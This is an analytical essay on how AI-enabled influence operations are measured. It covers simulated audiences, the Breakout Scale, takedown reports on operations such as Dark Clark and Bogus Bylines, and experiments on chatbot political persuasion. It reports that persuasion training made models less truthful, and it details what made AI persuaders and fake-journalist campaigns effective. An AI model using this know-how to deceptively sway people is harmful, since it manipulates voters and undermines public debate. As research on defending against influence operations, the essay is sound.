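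Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies to the same posts, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked the models whether each reply would succeed. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with people ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test is a little harsh, because a poster may have ignored a good reply or been half persuaded without saying so. But the models also erred in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many arguments that had failed with people, and GLM-4.7 rejected many that had worked. The choice of model therefore partly determines how gullible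 a simulated audience will be.

Errors can build up when simulated people talk to each other. In *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), 2,788 Americans discussed controversial topics in groups of four, and language models then played digital twins of the participants. Opinions within the human groups drew slightly closer together, with the spread of privately reported opinions falling by 0.10 on a six-point scale. In groups played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the spread fell by 0.34. In one discussion, a participant who thought the mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires still thought so at the end, while the digital twin's messages described a change of mind and its position moved to the opposite end of the scale. Training the model on human discussions removed much of the excess agreement, but not all of the errors in individual opinions.

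Some simulations pass a different check by behaving like older mathematical models of opinion. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that several groups of agents closely followed a classical averaging rule, and that the agents' openness to the group's opinion was over 80%. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on Italian social media data matched a standard model of opinion change across the population, although their opinions shifted more abruptly than the model's. These matches are weak support for using agents as stand-ins for people, because matching a formula is evidence about people only if the formula describes them. In *DEBATE*, the human groups were much more stubborn than the simulated ones.

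Simulations look better when compared with human studies on average effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated participants, reports correlations of roughly 0.85 and 0.5 between simulated and human effects in two sets of studies. The models overestimated the size of the effects in both. But predictions can correlate strongly with real effects and still be poor forecasts. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons drawn from a collection of US survey experiments. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that from predicting no effect every time.

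Shao and colleagues also found that a simulation can match human results without responding to the message at all. Many messages have almost no effect on people, so a simulation that predicts no effect will often be nearly right. GPT-4 passed a standard test of equivalence with the human result on 58 comparisons, and a prediction of zero also passed on 42 of them.

Their own test used a message reporting that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed intentions to speak up about the climate, either among people or among personas played by Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the simulation appeared accurate. But the message clearly changed people's beliefs about other Americans' views, by 0.351 standard deviations. The simulated change was 0.065, less than a fifth as large.

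Simulated audiences overreact in some studies and underreact in others, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction. They need a human comparison to tell whether a particular simulated audience is too easy or too hard to persuade. Even the favourable results may overstate the models' accuracy, because their training data could have included the original material. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the climate experiment in 20 out of 20 attempts, although it didn't reproduce the 79% figure.

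### When one model plays every part

In IO Factory's main runs, Gemma 4 31B designed the campaign's stories, wrote the operators' posts, chose the civilians' actions and rated how persuasive each post was. If the model is wrong about what persuades people, the same error affects both the posts and their ratings. The formula then records a change of belief in response to posts that might not persuade real people, and nothing in the simulation will reveal the mistake.

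Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had already automated both writing and scoring on ordinary hardware. Four small models wrote 11,520 political replies in the voices of eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one. One of the four, Qwen3-30B, then graded how well every reply fitted its persona, with no human raters. Median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and no model refused to write the replies. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, the share of far-left and far-right replies that Qwen3-30B rated as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

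Qwen3-30B didn't favour its own replies, which got the lowest average marks for persona in most of the comparisons. But the models writing and grading the replies could still have misread a persona in the same way, and the marks would not reveal it. The models did badly on a requirement that needed no judge, a target length of about 300 characters. Only 3% to 25% of direct replies came within a fifth of it. Olejnik did not measure persuasion or test whether human readers would find the text in character. The study therefore shows only that a cheap system can produce and sort partisan text that a model rates as in character.

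Circularity gets worse when a campaign learns from its simulated audience. Chen and colleagues found that people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signals of credibility. A campaign that revised its posts to score well with a simulated audience would drift towards what models favour. Its measured success would rise with each revision, while people might find its posts duller.

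Using a different company's model as the judge helps only somewhat, because the eight models in that study agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people. Human ratings are a better remedy. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to label the arguments because it wasn't one of the models under test, and they checked its labels against human ones.

Even with human participants, a study may not measure real persuasion if a model judges the outcome. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, the same AI persuader talked to people and to simulated versions of them, and the persuader's scores were comparable. This is some of the best evidence in favour of simulated audiences. But the scores came from a judge model that read the conversations, and it could have mistaken polite agreement for a change of mind.

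### What simulation is good for

Simulation is still useful because a researcher can't ethically release a thousand deceptive accounts into a real election, and couldn't rerun the election without them. IO Factory can simulate both without involving real voters, and it can trace every recorded change to its source. The Murcia team could raise the hostile share of a network to 45%, which no platform would knowingly permit. A propagandist could also use the same tools to rehearse a campaign.

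A simulation might also rank campaigns correctly while getting the size of their effects wrong, which would be enough for many purposes. When Shao and colleagues multiplied GPT-4's predictions by a correction factor estimated from the other experiments, the predictions' advantage over a forecast of zero rose from 10% to 66%. GPT-4 had distinguished strong treatments from weak ones fairly well but misjudged how strong they were. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern when it simulated an experiment on 61 million users. In the original experiment, messages showing that friends had voted raised turnout, and purely informational messages had no detectable effect. The simulated messages raised turnout by 5.6% and 1.2% respectively, so their order was right but their effects were exaggerated. The experiment is well known, however,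 so the model may have reproduced the order from its training data.

These successes involved different tasks from the comment ranking on which Pohl and colleagues found near-zero correlations. Averaging over thousands of people smooths out personal taste, and a message about someone's friends is obviously different from a bare reminder. In the ranking task, each ranking came from one person and covered three Reddit comments on the same subject, which differ much less. A simulated audience is therefore more likely to be right about whether to use friends' names than about which of two well-written posts will work better. Comparing the campaigns of two advanced models is closer to the second problem, especially if both write fluently and pursue the same plan.

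Simulations are more reliable for questions that depend little on psychology. A platform could use one to estimate how many people would see a campaign's posts if moderators removed the accounts after an hour instead of a day. The answer would depend on who follows whom, how the feed selects posts and how quickly the accounts publish, all of which the platform can check against its own records.

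## Reaching real people: the evidence of takedown reports

Unlike simulated users, who read whatever the program shows them, real users have plenty of other things to look at. The main public evidence on whether influence campaigns reach them comes from takedown reports, in which a platform, an AI company or an outside investigator describes an operation that it found and disrupted.

OpenAI organises its reports around who ran an operation, what they did and what impact they had. The company has good evidence on the first two because it can read the operators' prompts and see where they appear to connect from. For impact, it relies largely on public data, such as follower counts, views, likes and the outlets that ran a story. It can see an operator request a hundred comments, but only the platform where they are posted has data on how many people saw them.

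### How investigators grade impact

Raw figures are hard to compare across operations. It isn't obvious, for example, whether 10,000 YouTube views should count for more than a paragraph in a newspaper. Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale avoids this problem by ranking an operation by how far its material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. Nimmo later became an investigator at OpenAI, which uses the scale to grade the operations it disrupts. The rumour about the mayoral candidate and the hospital can illustrate the scale's six categories.

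| Category | How far the material travels | The hospital rumour would qualify if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | it circulates only in one local politics group |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each | groups for parents and football fans on the same platform pick it up |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | residents repeat it on Facebook, X and Telegram |
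| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream media | the local newspaper prints it |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplifies it | a member of parliament repeats it |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | the council changes its plans for the hospital because of it |

An investigator can assign a category within days, from public information and without running a survey. But the categories only rank operations and don't measure how much influence each one had. A single article in a small newspaper can put an operation in Category 4, while a video that a million people watch within one community on one platform stays in Category 1. The category also reflects the furthest point an operation reached, so one lucky placement can raise the grade of a campaign whose other posts nobody read. And an operation can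 reach Category 5 without changing anyone's opinion, if the politician who repeats the story already believed something like it.

The opposite complaint, that the scale ranks some dangerous operations too low, goes back to a case Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a commercial service used Claude to run fake personas that promoted political narratives for its clients. Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and become part of communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that covers three things the scale neglects: conversations between individuals and AI, integration into communities, and information inherent to AI models. The last would presumably include a false story that a chatbot has absorbed and repeats to its users.

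These additions are sensible, but they are much harder to observe than a newspaper article. Private conversations leave no public count of views, and a person who hears a fabricated story from a chatbot may never visit the site used to plant it. Investigators would need data that only the platforms and AI companies hold, so fewer people might be able to apply the fairer scale.

### A fake research center and seven fake journalists

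OpenAI gave its highest grade so far to Dark Clark, the Russian operation in its October 2026 report on "false fronts". Dark Clark reached Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a news summary of the report. The operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their activity seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

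The Russian operators appear to have used a fake persona, Mia Clark, to control a self-styled research platform called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

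AI did little of the campaign work. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They used it less often to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the fakes circulated online, and Antoniuk reports that a few of the claims spread far enough for fact-checkers and officials to rebut them.

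The Category 5 grade came from an episode that began in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

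The press coverage is good evidence that the event took place and drew a reaction. The evidence that the fake email caused it comes from the operators, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, though OpenAI evidently believed them about Peru. Even so, the grade reflects the reaction of one far-right Polish politician, who probably already had an opinion of Bandera before the event at the school in Lima.

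If the operators' account is right, their campaign got from Lima to the European Parliament with a fake email and some luck. It needed no network of personas or posting schedule, and real journalists spread it. In Anthropic's sandbox, a model scores well by managing many accounts across imitation social platforms over several weeks, so a campaign like this might score badly there. A high score may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for wide reach.

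The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, depended more on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. They placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one per invented journalist per month. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

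The same operators used the same AI tool to write the articles and the comments, but OpenAI graded the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The comments drew few likes, views or replies, whereas one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. Distribution seems to explain the difference, because an article starts with the outlet's existing audience, while a comment from an unknown account starts with none.

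The comparison is imperfect because most of an outlet's followers will have missed any given article, and not every article had to get past an editor. NPR found that one of the seven personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US news site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. By contrast, the UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

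OpenAI sees the same tendency across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, with those that place material in real media generally reaching further than those that rely on fake accounts. If "further" means a higher category, the finding is partly true by definition, because media coverage defines Category 4. The outlet's 2 million followers provide some independent support for the finding.

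In 2024 Nimmo argued that AI did not help operators with their main problem, distribution. "You can generate the content," Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024), but without a credible way to put it in front of people, "you're going to struggle". Bogus Bylines is a partial exception, because good prose can get an article past an editor and so give it an audience. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranian operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago.

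### An institute with borrowed experts

An operation can also look impressive and attract hardly anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its website listed famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. One, on migration governance, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

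In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former US official who worked on foreign influence, adds that the institute listed at least three current and former Council experts as affiliates. None of them had heard of the institute. Its website also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. While following up information from OpenAI, Meta discovered that the operators had also tried to plant papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

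Most of the social media posts promoting the institute got few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. Several Telegram channels connected with the operation did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of Category 3, which means it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching a real audience. OpenAI did not estimate how many of the Telegram followers were real, or how many had ever read anything about the institute.

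The summary above Brandt's article credits ChatGPT with building the institute, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI found that its models had written promotional posts and replies and made logos for Telegram channels, but had not produced the website's articles or country reports. Most of the articles it sampled were stolen. The institute drew its false authority from copying and from other people's names, methods available to operators long before language models.

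Brandt and OpenAI think the infrastructure matters more than the audience. Their concern is reasonable, since an institute with a two-year-old website and a long list of publications is more useful to a propagandist than one created last week. But potential reach is hard to disprove. Almost any failed operation leaves behind something its owners could reuse, so the argument would apply even to operations that never find an audience.

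### More material, few readers

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the network analysis company Graphika, provides the clearest evidence that AI has increased output without a matching increase in attention. In the nine campaigns it reviews, operators were producing more material and doing so faster, but the quality remained low, with broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from obvious templates. Judging by public engagement figures, the campaigns had only a limited ability to reach real audiences.

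CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitations of real media and political organisations. Its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in published articles. A Chinese network that republished state television stories under other names forgot to remove the broadcaster's logo from some pictures. Doppelgänger built some convincing copies of news sites, but its material often failed to attract people outside communities that already supported the Kremlin.

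Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's finding about quality may already be out of date, because when they wrote in November 2025, Bogus Bylines was placing articles with real outlets and nobody had yet exposed it. Their finding about audiences has held up better. In June 2026, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) described accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised data centers. OpenAI placed the campaign in Category 1, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), in which the case first appeared, also describes operators asking for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, which are the kinds of tasks that a campaign test rewards.

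In August X announced that it had identified a far larger number of accounts, a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000. Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, were posting about American AI and energy policy, complaining about electricity prices, grid strain and data center companies' profits. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, calls this X's first public takedown in years and warns against treating a network's size as a measure of its impact.

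DiResta used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, when platforms often gave outside researchers the posts they had removed. One release, from October 2022, covered six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the US midterm elections. Together they produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. The number of tweets alone would have made the networks sound formidable.

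Anthropic's September 2026 threat report differs in that Anthropic tries to judge how much AI improved an operator's speed, scale and depth. In influence operations, these mostly measure production. A propagandist who can write ten articles in the time one used to take gets a large uplift, even if the same few people read all ten. The Iranian and Moldovan cases that DiResta described in Lawfare are good evidence that professional propagandists find Claude useful.

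### Operators count finished steps too

People who run influence operations, like the people who test for them, can see what they have produced but not whether it changed anyone's mind. The operators still have to tell a superior or a client how the campaign is going.

The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT mainly to write these reports. The Iranian operators also drafted internal reports with it. One person promoting the Burke Institute repeatedly asked it for Russian summaries of the Telegram channels' activity, and the Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report had it write and polish their work reports. This use of ChatGPT helped OpenAI catch the Russians, whom Linvill described as underlings looking for a shortcut, "in the same way that a lot of us use AI".

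In 2024 journalists obtained internal files from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies that the US Treasury has linked to the Doppelgänger influence campaign. According to the files, the firm's network posted nearly 34 million comments in the first four months of that year. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Johns Hopkins political scientist Thomas Rid argued from the files that the firm exaggerated its success to win more money from the Kremlin. The firm also collected Western news coverage and official warnings about Doppelgänger as proof that the campaign was working.

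The figure of 34 million comments counts finished steps, much like a campaign execution score, and doesn't measure any effect on readers. It becomes less informative as AI makes comments cheaper to produce. A contractor with a capable model could double it next quarter at little cost, and the client would have no way to tell whether anything had improved.

If Rid is right, public exposure can help a contractor, because a report that describes its failing campaign as a serious threat gives it something to show the client. Investigators can reduce this problem by publishing evidence of low reach along with the evidence of deception. Rid's reading doesn't prove that Doppelgänger had no effect, though, because a contractor has a reason to exaggerate even if the true effect is small rather than zero.

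Inflated claims can also mislead outsiders. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisits a Russian operation that the company had first exposed a year earlier. The operation's earlier Category 3 grade was based on partnerships that were probably fictional.

### From little engagement to little effect

Most of the operations drew little visible engagement. That isn't enough to conclude that AI influence campaigns don't work, because visible engagement is an imperfect measure of who noticed them.

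Counting likes tends to understate reach, as the 2022 tweets illustrate. Suppose that every tweet had 17 viewers and that one viewer in a hundred likes a tweet. About 84% of the tweets would then receive no likes, which is what happened, but 17 viewers for each of 705,864 tweets comes to 12 million views. The like rate is an invented round number, the real views would have been spread much less evenly across tweets, and many could have come from other fake accounts. The figures show that the typical tweet had a tiny audience, but not that the total audience was tiny, let alone that nobody was affected.

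Fake engagement can make a campaign's reach look larger than it was. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and criticised the US, had 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views across about 4,500 videos, or roughly 27,000 views each. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that some videos had no comments and that others had comments probably written by fake accounts. Only YouTube could tell whether the views were mostly fake too, in which case the channels may have reached hardly anyone, or whether millions of people watched without commenting.

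Detection also favors careless operators, and the mistakes that *Cheap Tricks* describes helped expose the campaigns. An operation with fluent text, few accounts and no reused infrastructure is less likely to appear in any sample, so the known cases probably make the average operation look weaker than it is. Dark Clark supports this. Its Peruvian story had already reached the Polish press before OpenAI publicly linked it to Russia, and OpenAI found the link in the operators' paperwork. If the operators had written their own memos, OpenAI's records might still not include this operation, the most far-reaching one in them.

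The bias has limits, because journalists and fact-checkers have more reason to investigate a widely shared story than one few people have seen. Publishers of takedown reports also choose which cases to include. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so readers who treated them as a fair sample would overestimate what the ordinary operator achieves.

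Disruption cuts some campaigns short, so takedown reports understate what those operations could have done, though they don't distort the record of what the operations did. When X suspends an account in its first week, the account's low engagement shows what it achieved under X's defences, and an operator who faced weaker defences might have reached more people. Early disruption is a poor explanation for low reach in long-running operations. Bogus Bylines was active for about 15 months, and its comments still drew little attention. The Burke Institute's website was still online and publishing after OpenAI had banned the accounts that promoted it.

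A single company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI usually combine it with other tools and seldom confine themselves to one platform. The Stop News operators, for example, used other companies' AI to make videos for YouTube. OpenAI can therefore miss some of the audience and some of the AI use, which would lead it to understate both an operation's reach and AI's contribution. Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports as regularly as social media companies learned to do. A common format for incident data would make it easier to combine different companies' findings.

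CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, but VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if other people's accounts spread the story, as happened with the Russian network Storm-1516, whose stories drew far more attention than the accounts that planted them. An investigator who looked only at the original posts would underestimate the reach of such a campaign.

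Publishers of takedown reports also have interests that may bias their findings. An AI company has reason to exaggerate a threat, to show that its safeguards catch serious operations, but also to play it down, to show that its product did little harm. Graphika sells monitoring services and would profit from alarm, so its conclusion that most campaigns reach few people is more believable than the same conclusion from a company defending its own chatbot. X's owner also builds AI data centers, so he has an interest in portraying opposition to them as foreign. OpenAI has much the same interest, but it gave the data center campaign the lowest possible grade.

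Investigators would learn more about an operation's effects if it suddenly stopped while everything else carried on. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones had struck three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, widely shared posts on X claimed that Russian accounts had stopped posting in communities supporting Germany's AfD, Donald Trump and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traces the claim largely to a chart of web traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic came from the program that indexes pages for Yandex's search engine, which is unrelated to social media accounts.

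Graphika then counted posts from accounts in communities associated with the AfD. They published 40,365 on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. The Sunday count had risen or fallen by as much as 38% in the previous 11 weeks. These communities could still contain Russian accounts, since such accounts may not depend on Yandex. The episode does show how readily people treat an easily found number as a measure of influence. Six of the posts that made the claim had 6.3 million views between them.

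Finally, takedown reports describe the models operators were using when they were caught. Anthropic found that its misuse cases up to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only exception, which involved a Mythos or Fable model, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Mythos 5.1, which scored near the top of the sandbox test, came out in September. The engagement figures may hardly change if the newer models mainly let operators post more comments, but they could rise considerably if the models are better at getting fake journalists past real editors.

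## Changing minds once people are reached: AI persuasion experiments

A takedown report can show that a real news site published a fake journalist's article, but not how the article affected readers. To measure the effect of a message, researchers recruit participants, show it to a random selection of them, and compare their opinions afterwards with those of the participants who didn't see it. In these experiments, AI models change political opinions, sometimes by more than campaign advertisements or professional persuaders do. However, the participants have agreed to listen, usually in exchange for money.

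### How researchers measure a persuasion effect

In a typical experiment, several thousand people from an online survey panel first state an opinion, for example by rating their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to a group. One group talks with an AI model that has instructions to argue for the policy, another may read a single written message, and a control group gets nothing persuasive. Everyone then rates the policy again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the groups at the end:

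persuasion effect = average final opinion of the persuaded group − average final opinion of the control group

Suppose 500 people talk with a chatbot that argues for a new tram line, and another 500 chat with it about gardening. Average support for the line starts at 40 in both groups, then rises to 52 in the first and 43 in the second. The effect is the first group's 12-point rise minus the second group's 3-point rise, or 9 points. The gardening group may have moved because the first question made people think about trams. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the tram conversation is the best explanation for the remaining 9 points. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first answer, which makes the estimate more precise.

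The control group's task should be as similar as possible to the treatment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject, so any effect of simply spending time with a chatbot would appear in both groups and cancel out.

As with simulated audiences, an average effect of 9 points can come from many small shifts or a few large ones, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

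Some researchers report the share of people who support a policy instead of the average rating, which can make the same change look much larger. If 20 people out of 100 move one step on a five-point scale, from neutral to mild support, support rises by 20 percentage points. The average rating rises by only 0.2 of a step out of a possible four, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A 20-point rise in one experiment may therefore reflect no more persuasion than a 5-point rise in another.

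### Voters, policies and advertisements

Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science. In the Nature study, Lin and co-authors tested whether a chatbot could change voters' views of presidential candidates. Two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans each talked with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The conversations lasted about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

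The shifts were much larger in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 elections, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. One possible reason is that Americans had less left to learn about Trump and Harris. An additional experiment on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report double-digit effects there. If people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar subjects, an influence campaign might do better with data centers or a local mayor than with a presidential race.

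Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But different people saw those advertisements in different years, so the comparison is only approximate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to compare the two more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, running two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

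In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while others talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues borrowed an estimate from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two experiments' participants. The resulting comparison was 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots.

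These results are good evidence that a chat can move people further than an advertisement, but not that AI argument is more persuasive per minute than video. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, which would take most people two or three minutes to read, not counting the time they spent typing. The experiment also removed the problem of keeping people engaged, which is harder for chatbots outside it. A television viewer can absorb an advertisement while waiting for the programme to resume, but a chat needs someone who keeps typing.

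### Training, prompts and the number of claims

The *Science* study examined what makes a model persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg led the study, working with colleagues from several universities and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. The study covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 responses from people in the UK. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* explains that the researchers also varied the models' training and had the models use one of eight rhetorical strategies, such as storytelling or an appeal to moral values.

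Larger models were more persuasive, but size wasn't the main factor. Vargiu and Nai put the gain at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. In relative terms, additional training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and the best prompt by up to 27%, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. Chen and colleagues give the gain from the best prompt as 2.26 percentage points over a plain instruction to persuade, which implies a rise from about 8.4 points to 10.6. With every technique combined, the estimated effect was 16 points on average and 26 among people who were initially opposed.

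Training on examples of persuasive conversations made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as far larger ones. A small model might score badly in a sandbox because it loses track of its accounts within a simulated week, yet still be dangerous in a conversation that a human operator had set up. Persuading someone and running a campaign are clearly different tasks, and there is a hint that larger models can also be better at one than the other. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the first three of the four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in their 2026 paper, but its helpful-only version had the lowest domestic polarization score of the five models in Anthropic's first campaign test, though one model can't establish a pattern.

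The most persuasive prompt in the Science study told the model to supply facts and evidence. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for about half of the explainable variation in persuasion between models. Similarly, Lin and co-authors found that their chatbot became far less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

Models also became less accurate as they made more claims. Persuasion training and the information prompt both made models more persuasive and less truthful. AISI points out that this doesn't mean false claims are more persuasive than true ones. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones. The errors are a drawback for an honest campaign, but an operator who doesn't care about the truth loses little from them unless the audience notices.

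Audiences seem bad at noticing inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These percentages are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the number of claims would provide, because they rest on just 13 averages and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways.

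Chen and colleagues, however, found no overall benefit from the information prompt. Their first experiment used the same wording as the Science study, and the results varied by model. Their second experiment, in November 2025, assigned each participant a chatbot that argued against the participant's view. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

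| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive and Grok the least. This holds when the results from both prompts are combined, but the order depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, while Grok rose from last to second. The margins of error are also wide, because effects differed a lot between issues and directions. An operator would try several prompts and keep the best one, so an average over the two that the researchers happened to choose is a poor guide to what a model can do. When each model is judged by its better prompt, Claude and GPT-5 were practically level.

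The disagreement over facts may be partly about measurement. Chen and colleagues had a model rate how prominent sources and numbers were in each conversation, from 1 to 5, and found no association with changes of opinion. Counting claims measures something different, since a chatbot can make thirty checkable claims without naming a source for any of them. Chen and colleagues also object that banning facts, as the Nature study did, may make a model worse at conversation in general. Their strongest predictor of persuasion was urging people to take action, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot may do this more often once someone has begun to agree, so the urging could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

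### Tailored messages and short conversations

In the Science study, personalization added less than one percentage point, though people who worry about AI propaganda often expect it to be powerful because a model can write a different message for every reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) tested both personalization and the value of conversation itself.

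One experiment, on immigration, involved 1,862 Americans, and another, on politics in the classroom, involved 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing views in one of four ways. It wrote a single generic message, wrote a single message tailored to the reader's demographic details and opinions, argued with the participant over six turns, or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out people's own doubts instead of supplying arguments.

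Nearly all the treatments moved opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation made a clear difference. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments, so tailoring may still have a small benefit, which would be consistent with the Science study's figure of less than one point.

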